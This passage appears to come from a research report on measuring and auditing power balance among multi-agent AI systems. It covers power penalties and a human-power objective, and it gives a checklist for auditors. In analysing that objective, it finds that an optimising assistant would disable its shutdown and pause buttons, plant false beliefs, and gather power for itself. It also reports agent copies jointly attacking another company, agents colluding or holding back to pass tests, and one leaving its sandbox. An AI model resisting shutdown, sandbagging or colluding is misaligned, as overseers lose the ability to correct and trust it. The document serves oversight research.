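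Other researchers have worked on both gaps, usually without measuring how much power each agent has. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) trains teams while making selected members malfunction. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that teams trained to withstand attacks remained highly vulnerable to coordinated attacks on several members, and they propose training against such attacks. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes earlier methods for finding policies that still work when an attacker controls any group of agents up to a certain size.

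Li and Dennis also did not compare different ways to combine the power of several co-players. Their one experiment with more than two agents used a small game in which a divider places five coins in bins. Each bin has its own group of agents, who can accept or reject its contents. If they all accept, the payout is the number of coins times the number of agents in the group; otherwise, the coins are lost. Three of the four agents are accepters, who accept 90% of the time. Both algorithms found the best placement for every λ that Li and Dennis tried between 0 and 1.

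Suppose all four agents receive the payout. A coin in the divider's own bin is worth 1 and gives no other agent power over the divider. A coin in a bin shared with one accepter is worth 1.8 on average. That accepter could destroy the whole amount, but the average power over the three co-players is only 0.6, so the penalised value is 1.8 − 0.6λ. Even at λ = 1 this is 1.2, so the divider never moves its coins to its own bin. If it puts all five coins in a bin with one accepter, that agent has a power of 9 over it. If it puts three coins in a bin with one accepter and two in a bin with another, they have powers of 5.4 and 3.6. The average is 3 in both cases, so the penalty gives the divider no reason to split the coins.

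## Deciding what a balanced distribution is

The divider would split its coins if the penalty used the largest power held by any one co-player instead of the average, as Piazza and colleagues' penalty does. The penalty would then be 9λ with all five coins in one accepter's bin and 5.4λ with the coins split three and two. People describe both rules as balancing power, but the rules serve different aims.

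### Four meanings of balance

A designer who wants balance may mean that no agent is too exposed to the others, that no agent holds too much power over the others, that all agents have equal power, or that every agent keeps a guaranteed minimum. Meeting one of these aims does not ensure the rest. Take four agents, A to D, and measure power as the loss one agent could inflict on another:

| Arrangement | Largest exposure of any agent | Largest holding of any agent |
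|---|---|---|
| D can cost A, B and C 2 each | 2 | 6 |
| A, B and C can each cost D 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Each agent can cost the next one 1.5, in a ring | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Exposure and holding both total 6 in every row, because any power one agent is exposed to is held by another. Their averages are therefore always equal, and a limit on the average can't distinguish these arrangements. A ceiling of 3 on each agent's exposure would permit D's control over everyone else. If the ceiling applied to holding instead, it would permit the second arrangement, in which D is exposed to a total of 6 from the other three.

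Agents can be equal at any level of power. The agents in the ring would still be equal if each could make the next one lose 150. The Jain fairness index, which *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) uses to keep agents' workloads similar during training, doesn't measure the level either. For amounts w₁ to wₙ, the index is (Σw)²/(nΣw²). It is 1 if all the amounts are the same and 1/n if one agent has everything. It also depends on the units. Two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power score 0.80, but they score 0.74 if we count their 8 and 2 options instead.

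A guaranteed minimum concerns what an agent can do for itself, so it requires a measure of ability, such as individual power. Exposure does not measure ability, since it is zero for an agent that earns nothing.

### Exposure and holding

Li and Dennis's penalty limits an agent's exposure, but it can encourage one agent to dominate another when they have different rewards. Suppose two agents each earn 10 from their own work, and each could reduce the other's earnings by 4 through sabotage. Agent 1 can give up 1 of its earnings to put a lock on agent 2's tools. Agent 1 then unlocks them whenever agent 2 needs to work, so agent 2 still earns 10. But agent 2 can no longer commit sabotage, and agent 1 could reduce agent 2's earnings to 0 by keeping the tools locked.

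Agent 1's penalised objective is 10 − 4λ without the lock and 9 with it, so agent 1 buys the lock if λ is above 1/4. A stronger penalty gives agent 1 more reason to buy the lock, although doing so raises the total power in the system from 8 to 10. If agent 1 can also charge agent 2 a fee of 2 for access, its objective with the lock is 11, and it buys the lock at any λ.

A second penalty, with weight μ, could apply to the power an agent holds. Without the fee, agent 1 would buy the lock only if 4λ > 1 + 6μ, which is impossible when the two weights are equal. With the fee, μ would have to exceed λ by more than 1/4 to prevent the purchase. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes an earlier method that applies a similar pair of penalties to rewards. The method lowers an agent's reward when the agent receives less than others and, with a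 separate weight, when it receives more.

A penalty on holding power can also discourage help. An agent that supplies something worth 10 to a co-player could withdraw it, so the agent has a power of 10 over that co-player. If the agent earns only 1 for supplying it, it will stop once the penalty weight μ is above 0.1. To keep the help, a designer could add a second supplier, which lowers each supplier's power without reducing what the co-player receives.

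Powerful agents can vary widely in how they use their position. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports simulations in which four language-model agents draw on a shared resource. When the agents had equal positions, all six models tested divided the payoffs almost equally. Introducing a dominant agent lowered the paper's equality index by 4.1%, 10.2% or 20.5% on average, depending on the version of the game. In the version with the largest drop, dominant agents running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of the remaining pool, while those running on o3 took 20.5%. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones would do, but they show that roughly equal payoffs may depend on the restraint of whoever holds the power.

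### Combining values across agents

Someone who wants to compare whole distributions has to combine the agents' figures into one. For exposure, where high values are bad, a cautious rule gives most weight to the highest value. For ability, a cautious rule gives most weight to the lowest. Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual powers I, in bits, as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, some two-person distributions compare as follows:

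| Individual powers (bits) | Mean | Highest | Lowest | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −0.001 |

The mean is the same for the first two rows and much higher for the third. The lowest value is the same for 3 and 1 as for 10 and 1, so an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to provide the extra 7 bits. P rises with the extra bits, but so little that 10 and 1 still ranks just below 2 and 2.

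The reason is that a small gain raises P more when it goes to the weaker person. At 3 and 1, it raises P four times as much as the same gain for the stronger person, and at 10 and 1, 512 times as much. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also describes this trade-off in terms of options. If one person loses one of a large number of options, another person with the same number has to gain at least two to make up for it. A person with twice as many would have to gain at least five.

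*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other rules that researchers apply to agents' returns. One of them, the generalised Gini function, is a weighted sum of the sorted values, with the largest weight on the lowest. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the distribution (2, 2) scores 2 and (10, 1) scores 3.25, so a large enough gain in the highest value can always outweigh a loss in the lowest. Another rule multiplies the values. If the values are numbers of options, this ranks distributions the same way as the mean in bits, because adding bits is equivalent to multiplying numbers of options.

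P belongs to a known family of rules. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents with a rule whose parameter α moves the objective from the total of returns towards equality. When applied to numbers of options instead of returns, this rule with α = 1 + ξ ranks distributions the same way as P.

Unlike a mean, P always falls when another person joins the group, however powerful that person is. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, and four such people have a P of 0. This doesn't matter for a fixed group, but an assistant that could influence the group's size would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

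### The axioms behind P

Heitzig and Potham derive P from requirements that someone could accept or reject separately:

| Axiom | What it requires | A reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | P depends only on each person's individual power | It leaves out what people can do as a group |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's powers changes nothing | Some roles may justify more power |
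| Monotonicity | More power for anyone raises P | It makes 11 and 1 better than 10 and 1 |
| Independence | People with the same power in two situations do not affect how the situations compare | A person's position relative to others may matter |
| Disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | That person may be the one to worry about |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all capabilities equally leaves rankings unchanged | The same delay may be worse for people with little power |
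| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P | Going from 8 and 2 options to 4 and 4 lowers the total |
| Limited trade-off | Some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who was equally powerful | A large enough gain might be worth the loss |

The first four axioms, together with disempowerment focus, make P depend on a sum over people, with the same function applied to each person's bits. Delay invariance restricts that function to a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster, or an exponential that levels off. Heitzig and Potham then use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select the last of these. A further axiom, that one person's power in unconnected games adds up, leads to the logarithm in front of the sum. This logarithm does not affect rankings.

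However, disempowerment focus already rules out two of the three functions, because the function must level off as power grows if an all-powerful person adds nothing to the sum. A critic who prefers the mean therefore has to reject disempowerment focus as well as the two axioms about inequality.

Monotonicity and disempowerment focus are the hardest to accept for someone who wants to prevent concentration of power. P falls when a powerful person takes power from others, but not simply because one person has a lot of power. It works roughly as a soft minimum and puts no ceiling on anyone's power. Individualism also matters. Suppose two people each have 2 bits of power, one because they own the keys to four rooms and the other because a caretaker always leaves the same four rooms open. Their power counts equally in P unless the model predicts that the caretaker will lock a door at some point.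 Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also measure the power of groups.

The protection for the weakest also depends on the size of the group. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. At ξ = 1, the value their 2025 paper chose for this reason, this guarantee covers only one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits, P increases to −0.32, so the trade counts as an improvement by this measure. To protect one person's last bit against gains by a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and P would then rank distributions almost entirely by their weakest members. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

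### The long-term objective

An assistant's actions also affect how power changes over time, so Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P along each possible future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^u × 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ]

Here P(u) is the value u steps from now, γ is the assistant's discount factor, and η and ρ set its aversion to changes over time and to uncertainty. If η = ρ = 1 and we ignore discounting, two steps at P = 1 give L = 0, while a step at 2 followed by a step at 0 gives −0.32. The assistant chooses actions with higher L more often, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest L, in case the measure leaves out something important. The blog post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly warns that formal measures of empowerment may not be suitable for an AI agent to optimise.

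Since L combines people before it combines time steps, it doesn't distinguish a permanent advantage from taking turns. If one person always has 3 bits and the other always has 1, P is 0.68 at every step, and it stays 0.68 if they swap places at each step. Heitzig and Potham's appendix gives a version that reverses the order, first combining each person's power over their lifetime. Without discounting and with ρ = 1, that version favours taking turns if ξ is above 1.

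L also favours shorter futures if the model allows some to end before others. With γ = 0.9 and η = ρ = 1, a future that ends after one step at P = 1 has an L of 1. Adding another step at the same power reduces L to 0.07. To prevent this, a designer would have to make all futures equally long, or treat their final states as lasting forever.

Heitzig and Potham work out what an assistant with this objective would do in several simple situations. It would usually divide a resource equally between two people, unless a person's power rises steeply enough with the amount they receive. For example, if m units give a person m² bits of power and ξ = 1, it would give a single unit to one person but divide four units equally. It would ask for confirmation if people sometimes make mistakes. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a person's discounted chance of getting what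 they want is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once, and slightly lower than 0.96 if it asks twice.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working, unless it expected the person to press it too often. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without, and the limit is about one press in 11 opportunities. But their calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas L requires 2 to the power of the number of bits. With that corrected and ξ = η = 1, the limit is about one in 1,000. The assistant would therefore disable the pause button in many more cases than they report.

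P counts only human power, so it doesn't limit the assistant's own. Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant doing research might make discoveries that only it could understand and use, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. They also expect that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help those people reach their goals.

These derivations concern stylised situations and assume that the assistant has a good model of the world and of human behaviour. The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in which a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. The experiment involved only one person, so it did not test how to distribute power. A promised companion to the 2026 paper will cover estimating the measures at scale and testing them. The later paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which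 Heitzig co-wrote, is about the power of a single person. No experiment that trains an assistant on P with several people appears to have been published.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Yang and colleagues have trained assistants in settings with two people, a user whom the assistant helps and a bystander whom it ignores. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions carry into later states, over an episode with discounting. Call this total J. The disempowerment caused by an assistant's policy π is

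D = J(reference policy) − J(π)

The bystander is disempowered if D is positive. The researchers' theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment by some minimum amount and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference. If the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference policy, by a discounted total of at least η, and all other differences between the policies benefit the bystander by at most ε, then D is positive whenever ηδ > ε. The theorem mostly just adds up the bystander's losses and gains. Because ε has to cover every other difference between the policies, it would be hard to bound without measuring the bystander's empowerment directly.

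The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds in which boxes can block the way to goals. The researchers generated 100 random five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

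| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, and the differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. With more capable assistants, the objective mattered much more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander to stop it from interfering with the user. The other assistant had less reason to freeze it, because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment.

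Some of the disempowerment came from the assistant standing in the way. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could move any box didn't free it. This counts as disempowerment because the reference policy is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. It wouldn't count if the reference were having no assistant. The reference policy also changes from row to row, since a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. Comparing rows therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's capability on the bystander.

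The program's measure is also narrower than the definition. The program tries each possible first action, lets everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step window, and records where the agent ends up. It can detect that an assistant has blocked a corridor, but not that the assistant would block it if the bystander approached. Random actions do avoid a problem with using the agents' actual policies. During training, the user and the bystander followed fixed route-planning policies, and a planner that always makes the same move in the same situation has no effective empowerment.

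The range of 27% to 96% is for these layouts and is not an estimate for homes or offices. The generator deliberately starts the user where boxes can trap it, so that the assistant has something to do. Evidence from actual use is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them, but left the effects on other people to future work.

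Yang and colleagues also tried weighting both people's empowerment equally, in 110 layouts where an agent needs a key to earn its reward. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose and the user's fell. Under such a sum, one person's gain can still offset another's loss. For example, 3 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander give a higher sum than 2 and 1.9 (4 against 3.9), but a lower P at ξ = 1 (0.68 against 0.95).

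### The case against equal power

Equal power is hard to defend as a general aim if agents differ in skill. Suppose a team has ten decisions to make, each worth 1 if correct. An expert is right 95% of the time and a novice 70%. If the expert makes all ten, the team's expected total is 9.5. If they make five each, it is 8.25. The split reduces the most that either agent could destroy from 9.5 to 4.75, but it also lowers the expected total by 1.25.

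The split may not be worthwhile. If each agent is equally likely to fail, the split gives a lower expected result at every failure rate, because it makes total failure less likely but doesn't reduce the average loss enough. The split helps if total failure would be much worse than ten separate mistakes, or if an attacker would choose the most powerful agent. With such an attacker, the split gives a better average result if the chance of an attack is above 26%.

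Responsibility and trust are also reasons for unequal power. Naumov and Tao's result about elected dictatorships showed that ensuring someone is always responsible for a bad outcome can require giving one agent the final decision. And few people would trust an untested AI system with as much power over its operator as the operator has over it.

One reply is that a team can divide work by skill without giving anyone lasting control. Suppose the expert makes all ten decisions, but the team can replace it with the novice after one act of sabotage. In normal operation, the team still expects 9.5. If the expert is hostile from the start, the novice makes the other nine decisions and the team expects 6.3, a loss of 3.2. This is better than the equal split on both counts, provided the team notices the sabotage at once and can remove the expert.

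Another reply is that training may have created the imbalance. Xu and colleagues say that maximising total efficiency often produces leaders and followers. In simulated healthcare tasks with no reward for fairness, *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) found severe imbalance between agents trained with two standard methods, IQL and VDN, but balanced coordination with a third, MAPPO. The paper's own method lets a designer choose between dividing work equally and assigning it by skill, but the paper warns that strict fairness may reduce performance. These results are about workload, which can differ from power, but they are a reason not to treat every imbalance as evidence of superior skill.

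Trust in an agent can justify a very unequal distribution of power. But that trust applies to the agent as it was when tested, and a learning agent may behave differently after more training. If an agent has power because it is trusted, someone else needs to keep enough power to take it back.

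## Checking whether power has been balanced in a trained system

Someone who keeps the power to remove an agent also has to know when to use it. A developer's assurance that no agent can do much harm to another is only as reliable as the test behind it, and such a test can pass a dangerous system in at least six ways.

### Six checks, in order

An auditor should start with the quantity that the developer measured. A low power figure may only mean that the agents perform badly, so it should be read alongside the task return. An average can also hide one badly exposed agent. A table of how much each agent could harm each of the others would reveal this. If training lowered the measure that the developer reports, the auditor should add a second measure, since the agents may have learned behaviour that reduces the first without making anyone safer.

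The auditor should next check how the other agents behaved during the test. Agents that trained together may have learned to cover for one another. If B stops supplying a part and C steps in, A loses nothing, so B appears to have no power over A. With a version of C from another training run, A might lose everything. Testing with unfamiliar partners would expose this. The auditor should also record the best that each co-player could do for an agent, because a co-player that is already doing its worst can't do further harm and could appear to have no power. If the agents will keep learning after release, they should train for a while alongside a hostile co-player before the auditor measures again.

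The third consideration is the horizon, the number of steps the test covers. A one-step test would miss the failure of a pump that breaks only after two wrong settings in a row, but repeating the test with two, four and eight steps would reveal the jump in loss. The test can stop at the time the other agents need to respond only if the deviating agent can't extend that time, for instance by silencing an alarm.

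The fourth check is which coalitions the test covered, because agents that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, as B and C were in the redundant system. The most useful result is the size of the smallest group that could cause a loss above an agreed limit. If there are too many groups to test, the auditor should begin with agents that share a model, an operator or a means of communication.

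The fifth check is which states the tests started from. If a dangerous state comes up in one run out of 1,000, 100 ordinary runs have less than a 10% chance of including it. Even if they do include it, averaging over states will make the danger look small. The auditor should therefore start some tests just after an agent has made a mistake and others from states that an adversary has sought out, and report the largest loss.

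Finally, the auditor needs to know whether the search for harmful behaviour was exhaustive or used a learned adversary, which may have failed to learn. Planting a known weakness in the system can test for this. If the adversary finds it in three training runs out of ten, a single run that finds nothing is poor evidence of safety. Five such runs would still miss an equally well-hidden weakness about 17% of the time. Comparing coalitions of different sizes can also expose a weak adversary. A larger coalition can always do at least as much damage as a smaller one within it, because the extra members can behave normally. If the measured loss falls when the coalition grows, the adversary has missed a more harmful strategy.

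### What changes with language-model agents

These checks require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, a list of possible actions, and a reward that agents can lose. Systems built from language models often lack all three.

An agent can't take back an email it has sent, but a developer can build a copy of the environment for testing. Even in the copy, the model may write something different each time it starts from the same point, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs under each condition. Exhaustive search is also infeasible when the actions are text. An agent limited to ten-word messages and a vocabulary of 1,000 words could send 10³⁰ different messages. And without an agreed reward, it is unclear how much reward someone loses when an agent reads their password file.

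Several research groups have developed measures that avoid some of these requirements, although each captures only part of what an auditor needs.

### Authority over outcomes

A list of outcomes can replace a reward. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 599 things a coding agent might do, such as deleting a file outside its workspace or reading a credentials file. They examined 13 configurations across OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The participants were the main assistant, any agents it started, the human user and, in some configurations, a model that reviews the assistant's requests.

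For each outcome, the researchers identified the minimal sufficient coalitions. These are groups that can bring the outcome about but could not do so without every one of their members. The table shows how many participants the smallest such group needs:

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
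| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |

Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes, but it lets the assistant bring about all 599 alone. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the assistant's file-editing tool, yet it gives the same results as Build mode because the assistant can still run shell commands. An auditor who relied on the mode names would have misjudged both products. The average can also mislead. It is low for Gemini's Plan mode, which is nevertheless the most restrictive because it rules out most outcomes altogether.

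Chen and colleagues also score each participant. For each outcome, a participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or 0 if there is none. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex asks for approval, the assistant scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. Any assistants it starts can also score 0.764 without lowering its score, so adding agents can add holders of the same power without adding checks. Reviewers can also hold power. The model that reviews requests in Codex's automatic mode scores 0.457, partly because it can produce 134 of the outcomes by itself.

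This measures the ability to make something happen, which can differ from the ability to prevent it. If the outcome is that A receives its part, B and C would each score 1 in the redundant system and 1/2 on the assembly line, although either of them can stop the delivery alone only on the line. If the outcome is that A does not receive the part, they would each score 1/2 in the redundant system and 1 on the line. An auditor worried about sabotage therefore has to list the sabotage itself as an outcome.

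The method is suited to checking coalition size, but it does not measure how likely or harmful an outcome is. The researchers inspected the source code and ran experiments in which they supplied the reviewers' approval themselves, so their results show what a reviewer's approval would permit but not how often a reviewer would refuse. They may also have missed some ways to reach an outcome, in which case it could need fewer participants than the table shows.

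### Influence over a group's decision

Participants with the same permissions can still have unequal influence over a group's decisions. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, tested this with a naming game in which agents choose among three meaningless five-letter labels. The standard setup has 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it has heard, and at the start its memory contains only the label assigned to its model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent says a label to another. The game continues until the group agrees or time runs out.

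The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families. The strongest model's label won most often in every family, winning 78% of trials in Google's Gemma 4 family. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, which is close to chance.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how consistently each model repeats the majority label in its memory. They give each model a strength w, and in their equations a label spreads when its share of what the agents say, multiplied by w, is above the group's average. For Gemma 4, they estimate w at 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only those two models were present, the smallest model's label would tend to spread only if its share started above 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52), or 58%, which would take 14 of the 24 agents. This is a rough guide, because they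 estimated w from the same trials it is meant to explain, and the predicted and actual changes from round to round had a correlation of 0.65.

The experiment measures influence when no agent is deliberately trying to persuade the others, and the prompt doesn't mention that the group should agree. It also leaves out what is at stake, and Minegishi and colleagues did not test groups with a fixed communication structure or questions with a correct answer. Still, the result is a reason not to judge balance by how often each agent speaks, since all the agents in this game were equally likely to speak but their influence was far from equal.

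### Concentration of activity

Conversely, identical agents can end up doing very different amounts of the work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents with the same language model, prompt and tools. The agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks, under several rules about who could communicate with whom. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions, measured how much each agent contributed, and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent does everything.

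| Agents | Share of the most active 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

The first row is hard to interpret because a tenth of eight agents is less than one. Concentration clearly rises across the other three rows, but "elites" is a strong word, since even in the largest groups the remaining 90% of agents did 71% of the work. Elsewhere, Venkatesh and Cui put the top tenth's excess over an equal share at 24 percentage points. That doesn't obviously match the table, where the top tenth's 29% share is only 19 points above 10%.

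They attribute the trend to agents' tendency to build on ideas that have already attracted attention, which makes early leads grow. They also tested a rule that makes agents combine competing lines of work when too few have been merged. The rule reduced the concentration and raised task success by between 2% and 12%, depending on the task and on which agents could communicate with each other.

An auditor should test a system at the size at which it will run, because a result for eight agents may not hold for 512. An agent's share of the activity is a poor measure of its power, since one agent may post constantly and be ignored while another contributes only once but writes the final answer.

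### Empowerment estimated from text

Measuring empowerment requires neither a reward nor a list of outcomes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from records of what agents saw and did. A neural network learns to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, both with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action carries about the future. This is effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves.

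The first tests of the method used text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can also be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The method also worked when the same state was described in different words. In the grid world, its typical error was then 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counts each wording as a separate state.

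The most relevant test for an auditor used a shopping website where the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could administer the site. Entering valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. The method therefore identified when an agent gained access, without being told to look for logins. The negative score suggests that the method is inaccurate, since the true quantity can't be below zero.

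High scores can be misleading. In a customer-service test, small models outscored more capable ones because their invented tool calls produced a variety of error messages. In another test, Song and colleagues found that one model's score was surprisingly high because 40% of its runs had left the test website for the real internet. They treat this as a distortion because they want to measure capability, but in an audit of power, a high score should flag an agent that leaves its test environment.

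Low scores are more dangerous, because they can produce a false pass. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimated empowerment in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the available moves were the same. So an agent that is passive during a test, because of its prompt or because it is holding back, could appear to have almost no power. Comparing several prompts would help expose this. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss the power of an agent that works mainly by giving orders.

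### Copies that deviate together

A test that changes one agent at a time relies on the others behaving as usual. This is risky with copies of one model, because a misleading document or training flaw that affects one copy is likely to affect the rest. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

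Suppose an assistant and its reviewer are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in 10,000 cases. If half of each one's errors come from a cause that affects both, they are wrong together about once in 200 cases. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely lowers this rate, because the shared cause affects them all.

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent it is. If Gemini's assistant and its reviewing model always deviated together, they would count as one participant. The average number of participants needed with model review would then drop from 2.84 to 1.86 in the default mode and from 1.99 to 1.01 in Yolo mode. These are the same averages as without model review, so the reviewer would add nothing. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Human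 approval may also be a weaker check than it appears because, as Chen and colleagues note, people accept most of the permission requests they see.

An auditor can detect correlated deviation by giving all copies of a model the same misleading input and counting how often they fail together. If two copies each fail in 10 runs out of 1,000 and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10,000 runs. Five joint failures in those 1,000 runs would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The auditor should also treat the copies as one coalition, replacing them all at once with a hostile policy and measuring the loss.

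Using different models should make shared failures less common, but the naming game suggests that a strong model may still sway the others once they communicate. Reviewers are more likely to check independently if each records its decision before seeing anyone else's.

### An example report

This example and its numbers are fictional. Four agents called Picker, Packer, Loader and Scheduler run a simulated warehouse, and each has five possible actions per step. Packer and Loader are copies of the same model. The developer claims that no agent can lose more than 5 points through the others' misbehaviour, and cites an average one-step power of 1.2.

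| Check | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Measured the largest loss of task return to any one agent; each normally earns 30 |
| Others' behaviour | Kept agents outside the coalition on their current policies, then repeated the tests with partners from another training run, which changed no result by more than 1 |
| Horizon | Tested one and three steps; a supervisor can stop any agent within three |
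| Coalitions | Tested every group of one, two or three agents |
| Starting states | Used 100 states from normal runs and 100 that followed a wrong action |
| Search | Tried every sequence of actions, except for three agents over three steps, where a learned adversary did the search |

Time was the reason for the exception. Exhaustively searching the pairs over three steps took about five hours at 1,000 simulations per second, but searching groups of three would have taken 18 days.

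| Agents deviating | Steps | Largest loss from normal states | Largest loss after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Two | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 22 | 26 |
| Three | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Three | 3 | 17 found | 19 found |

The auditor finds that the claim is false. It holds for one agent acting for one step, the only case the developer tested. Over three steps, Packer and Loader can together make Picker lose 22 points from a normal state by blocking both of its exits. Packer and Loader are copies of one model, so the auditor considers a joint failure a realistic risk. A single agent can also make Picker lose 9 points if it acts just after a mistake.

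The learned adversary found smaller losses for three agents than the exhaustive search found for two, so it must have missed at least one attack. The true losses for three agents are therefore at least 22 and 26.

Next, the developer should give Picker a third exit that neither Packer nor Loader can block, and run Loader on a different model. The auditor will repeat all the tests after these changes and again after any further training.
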